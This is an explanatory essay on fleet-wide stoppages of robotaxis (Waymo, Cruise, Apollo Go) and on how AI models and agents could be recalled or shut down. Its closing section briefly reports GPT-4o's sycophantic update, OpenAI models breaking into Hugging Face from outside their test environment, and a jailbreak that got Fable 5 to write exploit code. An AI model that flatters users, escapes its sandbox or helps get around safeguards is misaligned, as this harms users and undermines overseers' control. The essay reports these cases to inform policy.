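Waymo tried twice to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones before California intervened. It first made operational changes after six incursions in Phoenix in April 2026, but seven more followed in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, bringing the total to 13.

That week a passenger, Elliot Slade, posted video from inside a car in a closed Bay Area construction zone. Slade wrote that the car had sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it. Waymo paused freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. In a statement quoted by SFist, the company said its cars safely passed through construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day".

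At that rate the cars would have passed about 380,000 zones between 11 April and 18 May, and 13 failures would be about one in 29,000. But all 13 were on freeways, while the 10,000 presumably includes many holes in city streets. The failure rate on freeways must be higher, perhaps much higher, but Waymo hasn't published the figure needed to calculate it.

The second attempt was the software update in June. Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in its first report to NHTSA, on 17 June, and gave details in an amended report on 2 July. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. All 3,871 affected cars had the update by 29 June.

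According to the amended report, Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Press accounts give a later date, and Sataua writes that freeway rides returned gradually from late July. The report is better evidence that some freeway driving resumed in June, since Waymo submitted it weeks before the later date. The first trips may have carried few or no passengers.

The cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. Rivers reported that Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That is 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The rate per mile may have fallen, because the fleet was larger in the autumn and Waymo had added freeway service in Austin, but the result is still disappointing for a completed recall.

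The public knew little of this at first. The best-known incidents were when the three cars entered the Highway 101 closure near Burlingame on 5 November and when a car tried to pass the Highway Patrol the next day. By coincidence, Waymo finished updating its fleet on 6 November to respond better to police directing traffic at intersections. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this update followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

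Waymo also reacted more slowly than it had in the spring. It restricted freeway driving the day after the May incursions, but in November it kept carrying passengers on freeways for six days after the Burlingame incident, and three more cars entered closed lanes in that time. Waymo paused freeway rides on 11 November, the day California's restriction took effect.

The failure of the earlier remedies was central to the state's case. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", and that the hazard lay in "recurring incursions". The order, which became public on 17 November, also bars Waymo from testing driverless cars on the state's freeways.

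Waymo told the Associated Press that its own, wider pause was temporary but didn't say how long it would last, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). California has no power over cars in Arizona, Florida or Texas, but those cars use the same driving system, and the first six incursions were in Phoenix. Waymo would have struggled to defend continuing freeway rides there if a car had then hit a road worker.

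The recall of 19 November covers all 4,488 cars, including those with Waymo's newer, sixth-generation system, which the June recall left out. Waymo filed it as a new defect, in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The causes may well differ from those in June, in which case Waymo could truthfully say that the June update fixed what it was meant to fix. The DMV's spokesperson called the May incidents "similar". That seems the more useful view, because people working in the closed lanes face the same danger in both cases.

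As December began, Waymo was still working on the remedy. Both the restriction and the wider pause remained in place.

### How much driving it takes to verify a remedy

None of Waymo's first six recall reports gives a failure rate before and after the remedy. When a fault is rare, measuring its rate after the remedy takes a great deal of driving.

Suppose cars enter closed lanes at random, at an average rate of *r* times per mile. The chance that they drive *n* miles without doing so is e^(−*rn*). If a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance at some rate, we can reject that rate with 95% confidence. The highest rate that survives this test satisfies:

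e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

For a limit of one incursion per million freeway miles, *n* is the three million clean miles mentioned earlier. If an incursion happens, the test has to run longer.

| Incursions during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below one per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million |

A good fleet can easily fail the shortest version of the test, which requires three million miles without an incursion. If its true rate is one incursion in two million miles, half the rate the standard allows, it has only a 22% chance of passing. At one in ten million, the chance is 74%. A regulator that accepts only a run with no incursions will often keep a repaired fleet off the freeway, so it would be fairer to set the longer distances in advance as well.

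The formula also treats incursions as independent, but Waymo's come in groups. Seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area on a single day. A hundred cars passing the same closure correctly is strong evidence about that arrangement of cones, but much weaker evidence about the next. Three million miles past many different closures would be much stronger evidence than three million on a few familiar routes, so the three-million-mile figure is a minimum.

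Software changes cause the most trouble. Waymo hasn't published what share of the fleet's four million weekly miles was on freeways last summer. If it was a tenth, the cars would have driven about 5.6 million freeway miles from 25 June to the end of September. If none of them entered a closed lane in that time, as the dates in the new recall suggest, the upper bound on the rate would have been about one incursion per 1.9 million miles. Waymo would have passed the test comfortably, and would still have passed if freeway driving had resumed only in late July.

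At that rate, there would have been about one incursion in the next 40 days, but there were 11. Grouping explains part of the difference, since three cars entered the same closure in Burlingame. Roadwork may also have changed, or the cars may have started using different freeways. A later release may also have weakened the June fix. Nobody has shown that it did, but the school-bus fault also came from a new release.

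If a regulator counted only the miles driven on the current version and Waymo issued a release every six weeks, no version would reach three million freeway miles. On these assumptions, each would cover just 2.4 million before the next replaced it. The older miles are still relevant, because most of the software carries over from one release to the next. A reasonable compromise is to keep counting them as long as each new release passes a simulated rerun of every past incursion. The rerun would catch the return of an old mistake, but not a new one at an unfamiliar layout.

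### The data that would settle the question

The most useful figures would be how many freeway closures and stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered under each software version, and how many they handled wrongly. Miles driven are a poor substitute, because a car can drive a hundred miles of freeway without encountering a closure.

Waymo can't produce these figures reliably from its cars' records alone. The spring incursions happened partly because the software failed to recognise construction zones, and a car that doesn't recognise a zone may not record passing it. Highway agencies know when and where they close lanes, so investigators could compare their schedules with the cars' routes. Some places already have independent records for school buses. The Austin bus in the January incident had exterior cameras to film vehicles that ignore its stop arms, and the same footage would show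 how often human drivers pass the bus.

Whether the recall worked also depends on what caused each wrong response. The recall failed if the software's old priorities caused most of the school-bus incidents after November 2025. If most were caused by remote assistance errors, as in January, the recall may have worked, and Waymo needs to fix its remote assistance.

A staged rollout allows a more reliable comparison than looking at the fleet before and after an update, because cars with the old and new versions drive on the same roads in the same weather. If Waymo chose at random which cars to update first, a difference between the two groups would be good evidence that the update caused it. The school-bus rollout took only 12 days, which is probably too short to compare such rare events, and a longer rollout would leave more cars with a known fault. But Waymo could also compare the two groups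 on more common warning signs, such as how early a car slows for cones or how often it starts to move before a bus folds in its stop arm.

NHTSA can demand most of this for school buses in its recall query. The query is meant to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny reported that NHTSA hasn't published its total count of incidents. Publishing that count, with the number of school buses the cars encountered before and after 17 November 2025, would let outsiders work out whether the update helped.

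## Is a stopped fleet a safe fleet?

A parked fleet of driverless cars hurts nobody while engineers work on a repair, but the cars first have to get out of traffic and into a parking space. A car that stops in a lane can hold up an ambulance, and on a fast road another driver may run into it. In the worst outages so far, the cars stopped when they were unsure or lost contact with the operator, roughly as their designers intended.

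### Cruise loses contact with its cars

On the evening of 18 May 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documents described in WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Staff couldn't see where the cars were or talk to the passengers. They also couldn't remotely steer stopped cars to the side of the road, because that system needed the same connection. Cruise said its fallback systems had let the cars pull over by themselves, but according to the documents, the cars were sitting in the street.

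On 28 June, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server. As many as 20 of them blocked part of downtown, some in crosswalks. Near Golden Gate Park, stopped Cruise cars trapped a paratransit bus and a driver named Calvin Hu, who eventually got out by driving over the kerb of the median. *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*, which summarises WIRED's reporting, says Cruise lost contact with cars at least four times from May 2022 onwards. The cause of the June server failure is not public.

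In the next failure, on 11 August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district. Cruise blamed an external cause, "wireless connectivity issues", according to Autobody News' *Cruise Explains Driverless Robotaxi Traffic Fiasco in San Francisco*. The AI Incident Database adds that a nearby festival made the problem worse, presumably because the crowd's phones were competing for the same network. If so, a fleet that needs a mobile signal is most likely to lose it when the streets are crowded.

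California already required operators to certify that they had a two-way link to each driverless car. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told WIRED that losing the link might violate Cruise's permits. The rule seems sensible, but it doesn't specify where a car should go when the link fails.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited at the junction for the answer.

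This worked for several hours. The timeline below draws on Smart Cities Dive (2025) for the start of the power cut, Waymo's (2026) filing to the Public Utilities Commission, and the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The power cut begins. It peaks two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected |
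| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation. Firefighters have to move a Waymo car to let other units in |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for a call near Natoma and 7th Streets. A disabled Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
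| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area, and repeats the message at 5:37 |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car that is fully blocking Grant Avenue, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up its efforts to park cars or bring them back |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

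At first, Waymo kept the number of stalled cars confidential. At a conference before the Commission on 9 January, its representative acknowledged only a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the Commission's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help.

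Those figures count stops, not cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) later wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which is impossible if only 829 were there. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, though Waymo says its retrievals include cars parked out of the way. Waymo also points out that some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic signals, since confused human drivers were also on the streets.

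The 1,593 stops of at least two minutes add up to at least 53 hours of stationary time. The city found 42 separate reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one car. In seven, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. The city thinks its records undercount the problem because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports. It also admits it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

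Waymo's phone line for first responders failed along with its remote assistance. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called the line 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on it, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly, as he had needed to do in June 2025 after five calls to the same line got no effective response.

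Suspending the service stopped new pickups after 5:55 but didn't clear the streets. Hundreds of cars may still have been out, and each had to get through dark junctions to reach a parking space or depot. Waymo would probably have done better to begin a full withdrawal at 3 p.m., when it was already calling some cars back and staff could still keep up with requests. That was harder to see at the time, because the cars were handling the conditions and people still needed rides.

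### How a rare request becomes a backlog

An invented example shows how quickly this kind of system can fail. None of the numbers are Waymo's.

Suppose 800 cars share 15 remote staff, who each take one minute to answer a request. On a normal afternoon each car sends a request once every 80 minutes, so the staff receive ten requests a minute and can answer 15.

Now the power fails. Each car meets a dark signal every five minutes and asks for confirmation at one in eight of them, which adds 20 requests a minute. The total is now 30, twice what the staff can handle, so the queue starts to grow by 15 cars a minute. It grows more slowly as time passes, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. If *w* cars are waiting, the queue grows each minute by:

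30 × (800 − *w*)/800 − 15

| Minutes after the power fails | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125 | 8 minutes |
| 20 | 211 | 14 minutes |
| 30 | 270 | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 358 | 24 minutes |

The queue levels off at 400 cars, half the fleet, even though each car handles seven out of eight dark signals without help. The example understates the problem in some ways, because it leaves out the cars stuck behind a waiting car and the likelihood that a confusing junction takes longer than a minute to assess.

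The queue can also continue after its cause has ended. If the power came back after 30 minutes but the waiting cars still needed answers, the staff would take another 41 minutes to catch up.

In this example, hiring enough people for the worst day would mean doubling the staff, most of whom would have little to do the rest of the year. Having the cars send fewer requests is much cheaper. If they sent a request at one dark signal in 32, the staff would receive 15 requests a minute and could just about handle them.

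Since the blackout, Waymo has been able to mark a region as having lost power, so that cars there ask staff for help less often, and an alert goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. The alert has no obvious drawback, but asking less often removes a human check at a time when other drivers are behaving unpredictably. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can manage most dark junctions, but Waymo didn't report in its filing how often a staff member's answer stopped a car from making a mistake.

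Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge". The safety engineer Philip Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable", as Smart Cities Dive reported. Koopman's view is more convincing. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. It therefore knew that power cuts produced requests, and could have estimated how many the whole fleet would send.

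### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had a worse failure in Wuhan three months later. Late on 31 March, police began receiving reports that its cars had stopped in the middle of roads and couldn't move. According to Reuters (2026), a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), estimates that 80 to 100 cars stopped, many of them on the city's ring roads, where several drivers hit them from behind. Police reported no injuries.

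One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when the car stopped abruptly. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. Calls to customer service went unanswered, and after about half an hour an automated message cited a "network issue". The trip, which normally took 20 minutes, lasted nearly two hours, as Wang reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

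Investigators have published very little about the cause. Police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure", which could describe almost any fault. On 2 April a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish their findings. By early September Baidu still hadn't disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

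The cars most likely lost their connection to Baidu's servers and stopped where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more probable than a fault in the driving software because so many cars stopped together. Lu's experience fits this too, since the car was evidently able to drive but left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. But a mistaken command from a working server could have looked much the same to a passenger. The difference matters to other operators because a lost connection calls for a remedy in the cars, while a bad command calls for one in the command channel.

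### China's response

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that rides had stopped throughout Wuhan. China's industry ministry and two other agencies then met officials from cities with robotaxi programmes and told local governments to review their safety monitoring. China also stopped issuing new permits, according to unnamed people cited in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Companies couldn't add cars, start new tests or expand to new cities. Regulators had paused approvals before, for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work.

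The 2026 freeze limited growth but left existing fleets on the road. Apollo Go's rivals Pony AI and WeRide both said their services were running normally. The freeze seems a proportionate way to treat companies whose cars hadn't stopped but might have the same weakness. It would have been more useful if the authorities had also told those companies what the weakness was.

The government finished its review in late June and had resumed issuing permits in some cities by 24 July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first new permits went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

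Apollo Go has only partly reopened in Wuhan. Residents saw its cars on the road again in early July, some with safety drivers. On 3 August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could book rides in three districts, although FintecDaily found that customers in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. In November, local authorities told a resident that Apollo Go was testing in the city's economic development zone to prepare for a phased return of commercial service, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). It is hard to tell from these accounts how many paying passengers the cars carry, but full service had not returned nearly eight months after the outage.

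China has also written a national standard that covers lost connections. 王 reported in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (2026) that the version drafters completed in June prohibits the driving system from depending on remote assistance to drive and requires the car to bring itself to a safe stop if communications fail. The government published the finished standard in August, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026).

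A lot depends on what counts as a safe stop. If the unofficial account of Wuhan is right, the cars there stopped on their own, in what their software treated as the lowest-risk state available. They would already meet a standard that accepted a standstill in a ring-road lane, so such a standard would not change what they do.

Apollo Go updated its terms on 18 August. Passengers who book a ride now accept known risks that include network failures, power failures and hacking, but drivers who come up behind a stopped car have not agreed to those risks.

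### Four ways to take cars off the road

An operator or a car's own software can stop a fleet in several ways, but each needs something that may be missing in an emergency.

| Method | Data link | Staff | Road space | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt immediately | None, if the car decides | Crews to fetch the cars, and people to talk to passengers | The lane the car is in | A car that can't trust its own sensors or steering, or that may have hit someone |
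| Pull over | None, if the car picks the spot | Crews, but with more time to arrive | A kerb space or hard shoulder for every car | A lost network, or an intruder in the operator's servers |
| Finish the trip and take no more | Not for ordinary driving, but needed for remote help | The usual remote staff | A drop-off point, then somewhere to wait | A rare software defect |
| Withdraw in phases | Needed throughout | Remote staff, dispatchers and depot workers | Open routes and room at the depots | A defect or a power cut that leaves the network working |

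For most software defects, letting cars finish their trips is safer than it sounds. Cruise's worst estimate for the fault that made one of its cars drag a pedestrian was one such injury in ten million miles. If 800 cars with a fault that serious each drove another five miles to finish their trips, they would cover 4,000 miles in total, and the chance that the fault would injure anyone would be about one in 2,500. When around 100 cars stopped dead in Wuhan, there were several rear-end crashes, which caused no reported injuries but could have. With Waymo's construction-zone fault, cars would need to finish their trips on ordinary streets.

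An immediate halt makes sense when moving even a few more feet would be dangerous. The Cruise car injured the woman further by pulling over when it should have stayed where it was. A fleet-wide order to pull over therefore needs an exception for any car that has just had a collision or can't determine whether it has.

Pulling over also takes up a lot of room. If each car needs 21 feet of kerb, the 829 Waymo cars in the blackout area would have filled about 3.3 miles of it, in a city where free kerb is scarce even on an ordinary Saturday. The cars weren't all there at the same moment, but many would have needed spaces near the same few junctions, and some would have circled or double-parked.

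Each car needs instructions stored on board for when the network fails. A reasonable default would be to keep driving while the route is simple, then leave the fast road and park in the first legal space. Nobody would then notice a brief loss of signal. A car that met an odd arrangement of cones during the outage could not request remote help and might still stop in a lane, but one stopped car is a much smaller problem than a hundred.

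A cyberattack reverses some of these preferences, because finishing the trip gives an intruder more time and a phased withdrawal relies on servers the intruder may control. If the software on board is still sound, the cars should ignore further remote instructions and pull over by themselves. If the intruder has altered that software, an immediate halt is better, preferably through a part of the car that the altered software can't control. But if cars stop in place whenever they lose their connection, an attacker can block a city by jamming the radio signal, which takes much less skill than breaking into Waymo's systems. That attack would achieve little if the cars cleared the road before stopping.

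Phased withdrawal is the most orderly method, but it depends on the most things still working. During the blackout, Waymo's own facilities lost power. Cars waiting their turn can also run out of charge. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and blocked the road, as Popa reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026), and tow trucks had to remove them. An operator that withdraws its cars in waves has to make sure the last wave keeps enough charge to wait and then drive back.

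### Drills and data

In its February filing, San Francisco asked the state to require operators to write emergency plans sized to their fleets, test them with local agencies in tabletop and on-road exercises, and revise them as the fleets grow. Two months before the blackout, Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, and a co-author had similarly argued that regulators should make companies take part in simulated emergencies rather than wait for a real one. Waymo told the Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rulemaking needed to address.

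The city's proposal is more convincing, but the type of exercise matters. A tabletop exercise, in which officials and managers talk through an imaginary disaster, would expose an unanswered phone line or a dispute about who can order a withdrawal. It probably wouldn't have exposed the flood of confirmation requests, because nobody at the table would have known how often 800 cars would send them. To find out, Waymo could have run hundreds of simulated cars through a simulated blackout and sent their requests to its real staff.

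Operators need to test on the street what cars do when they lose the link. An operator could cut the connection to single empty cars at quiet times, in many places, and record where each one stops. If 300 cars in a row get out of the traffic lanes, the failure rate is very probably below 1%, at least in conditions like those of the test. In a fleet of 800, that could still leave up to eight cars stuck in lanes. The operator would then have to repeat the test with groups of cars, because a car tested alone never has to compete for a parking space.

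A full withdrawal is easier to rehearse. The company could order every car out of one district at rush hour on an ordinary weekday, without warning the remote staff. It could then measure how long it took for half the cars, 95% of them and the last one to leave the traffic lanes, how many cars a person had to fetch, and the longest wait on the emergency line.

Operators could also publish most of these figures for real outages. Waymo's count of 1,593 stops is much less informative without their lengths. The cars stood still for a total of 53 hours if the stops averaged two minutes, or 266 hours if they averaged ten. SFCTA reported that Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car. Waymo has published a worldwide staffing figure, but this doesn't show how many people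 were available to San Francisco on the night of the outage.

Waymo treats the detailed stoppage records in its quarterly reports as confidential. Exact times and places might reveal something to competitors about where its customers are. That is a reason to round the figures or publish them a few months late, but it hardly supports keeping them from the fire department.

The city said in its filing that companies cooperate best when they are waiting for a permit. Regulators could therefore require an operator to pass a drill before each large increase in its fleet, for example by getting 95% of its cars out of traffic lanes within 20 minutes.

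## Do the lessons hold for general AI models and agents?

A regulator can make a robotaxi company pass a drill because the company needs a permit to grow. In the United States, companies generally don't need a permit to release a general AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Whether anyone can stop a model after its release depends mostly on who holds its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model.

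OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models in data centres and answer customers' requests over the internet, so they control every copy much as Waymo controls its cars. Other developers publish the weights, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a copy. Either kind of model can power an agent, a program that takes actions such as editing files or sending payments, often inside a customer's systems and with the customer's passwords.

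| | Who can update it | Who can stop it | What keeps running after a stop | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi fleet | The operator | The operator, or the authority that issued its permit | Cars still looking for a place to park | The operator, passengers and people stuck behind the cars |
| Model served from data centres | The developer | The developer, its cloud host, or a government that can give them orders | Nothing, though people may still act on old answers | The developer and its customers |
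| Downloadable model | Whoever runs each copy | Whoever runs each copy, or the data centre that hosts it | Every copy whose owner ignores the request | Users who comply, and anyone harmed by the copies that remain |
| Agent in a customer's system | The developer for the model; the customer or a software vendor for the rest | The developer, by cutting off the model; the customer, by cancelling its passwords | Programs the agent has started and jobs it has half finished | Mostly the customer |

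### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the likely cause. In one stage of training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

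The update had generally done well on automated tests, but none of those in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but a small trial group of users liked it, and OpenAI released the update.

That trial worked like the first step of a staged rollout, and it failed because OpenAI was measuring approval, and flattered users have little reason to complain. Robotaxi faults are easier to catch in this respect. If a Waymo car passes a school bus, the bus driver will probably report it.

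OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the fault was clear. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days.

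Waymo needed 12 days just to install its school-bus correction. OpenAI was faster, partly because it had a sound earlier version to return to and partly because all the copies were on servers it could reach. Like Waymo with floods, it applied a crude limit first and a proper remedy later. But a rollback only stops new bad answers, and it could not restore the job of anyone who had quit that weekend on GPT-4o's encouragement.

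### Models nobody can recall

Paul Roetzer, founder of the Marketing AI Institute, pointed out after the rollback that "if this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back". Microsoft had already run into this problem in April 2024, when its researchers published the weights of its WizardLM-2 model and soon took them down because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had already copied the files then reposted them elsewhere, 404 Media reported at the time.

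A developer in that position can publish a corrected version, ask people to switch, and ask websites and cloud companies to remove the old one. These steps could reach a large share of ordinary use, because most people rent the hardware needed to run a very large model. They won't reach a criminal with a private copy, the person a regulator would most want to stop.

Downloading has an advantage for honest users, though. A hospital that runs its own copy doesn't get a bad update unless it chooses to install it, and no company or foreign government can switch the copy off. But the hospital has to find out about faults and fix them itself, which many computer owners failed to do before the Slammer worm in 2003.

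### Agents that stop halfway

Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's appointments from an old booking system to a new one when the developer cuts off the model. Some patients may now have two appointments and others none. The interruption has left the records in a worse state than if the agent had never started or had run for another ten minutes.

Robotaxis have a minimal risk condition for this reason, and an agent needs one too. For the booking agent, it would be the last point at which every patient had exactly one appointment. Database engineers already group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Emails and bank transfers are harder to reverse. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes tools that can undo or void an agent's actions. For payments, this would require the bank's cooperation as well as the developer's.

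An orderly stop would start with the customer, who can bar the agent from new tasks, let it finish or reverse the current one, and then cancel its passwords. If an intruder controls the agent, the customer should cancel the passwords first and repair the records later.

The developer's shutdown switch also can't repair other people's computers. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside their test environment. OpenAI could stop its models, but Hugging Face still had to secure its own systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. California had made a similar complaint about Cruise.

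### A government order stops a model

The closest equivalent to a robotaxi suspension came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a few trusted cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either version.

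Anthropic switched both off for everybody. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. A robotaxi operator knows where each car is, so it can obey an order about freeways without stopping service elsewhere. An AI company can limit a shutdown to certain users only if it has already identified its users, which reduces their privacy.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The seriousness of the jailbreak is disputed. According to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, described the technique as giving access to a working "cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw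 the model. Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. They included its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of downloadable models.

If Anthropic's test is right, the order did very little for security, because an attacker could have used one of the other models. When a city stops a defective robotaxi fleet, its passengers mostly switch to drivers who don't have that defect, whereas people who want to misuse an AI model that a government has stopped look for another one that will do the same job.

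Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The company restored Fable the next day. It reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. As with some of Waymo's recalls, that figure covers one known fault and doesn't measure how well the classifier would work against new jailbreaks.

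### Was access to Fable an export?

California's DMV must cite a listed ground to stop a fleet. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The department relied on export law, which lets it impose an immediate licence requirement on a company by letter. Rozenshtein writes that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before, and Tech Policy Press considered that precedent more important than the dispute over the jailbreak.

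Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a person who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as releasing the technology, because regulators have traditionally classed cloud computing as a service. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, although the letter covered foreigners from every country.

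The government's best reply is probably that users can distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

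Rozenshtein finds the government's legal theory more plausible than the Review does, but also wants Congress to write proper standards. Such standards seem needed whichever of them is right about export law. Robotaxi companies at least know which agency can stop them and how to ask for a hearing.

### Three things a government might stop

People who call for an AI off-switch may mean stopping training, stopping sales or stopping copies that are already running. Stopping training is the least disruptive, because nobody depends on an unfinished model and engineers can save their progress and resume. It is also the hardest to justify with evidence, because the finished model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. Stopping sales and stopping running copies are nearly the same for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, but very different for a downloadable model, because a ban on new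 downloads leaves existing copies working.

| Power or proposal | Training | Sales or release | Running copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | The developer must be able to stop it | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | The developer must be able to stop those it controls |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | No express power to stop it | The Commission may request a restriction or withdrawal | The Commission may request a recall |
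| US export order (June 2026) | Not covered | A licence for access by foreign nationals | In practice, every served copy of two models |
| Anthropic's and Amodei's proposals (2026) | The government could block risky training | The government could block deployment | Blocking deployment would stop served copies but not downloaded ones |

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to build the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training and of every copy under its control. This requirement left out copies that other people had downloaded. But the bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down certain customers' models, which could have included some downloaded copies on rented machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting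 that it regulated models based on their size and cost, with too little attention to where people used them. SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

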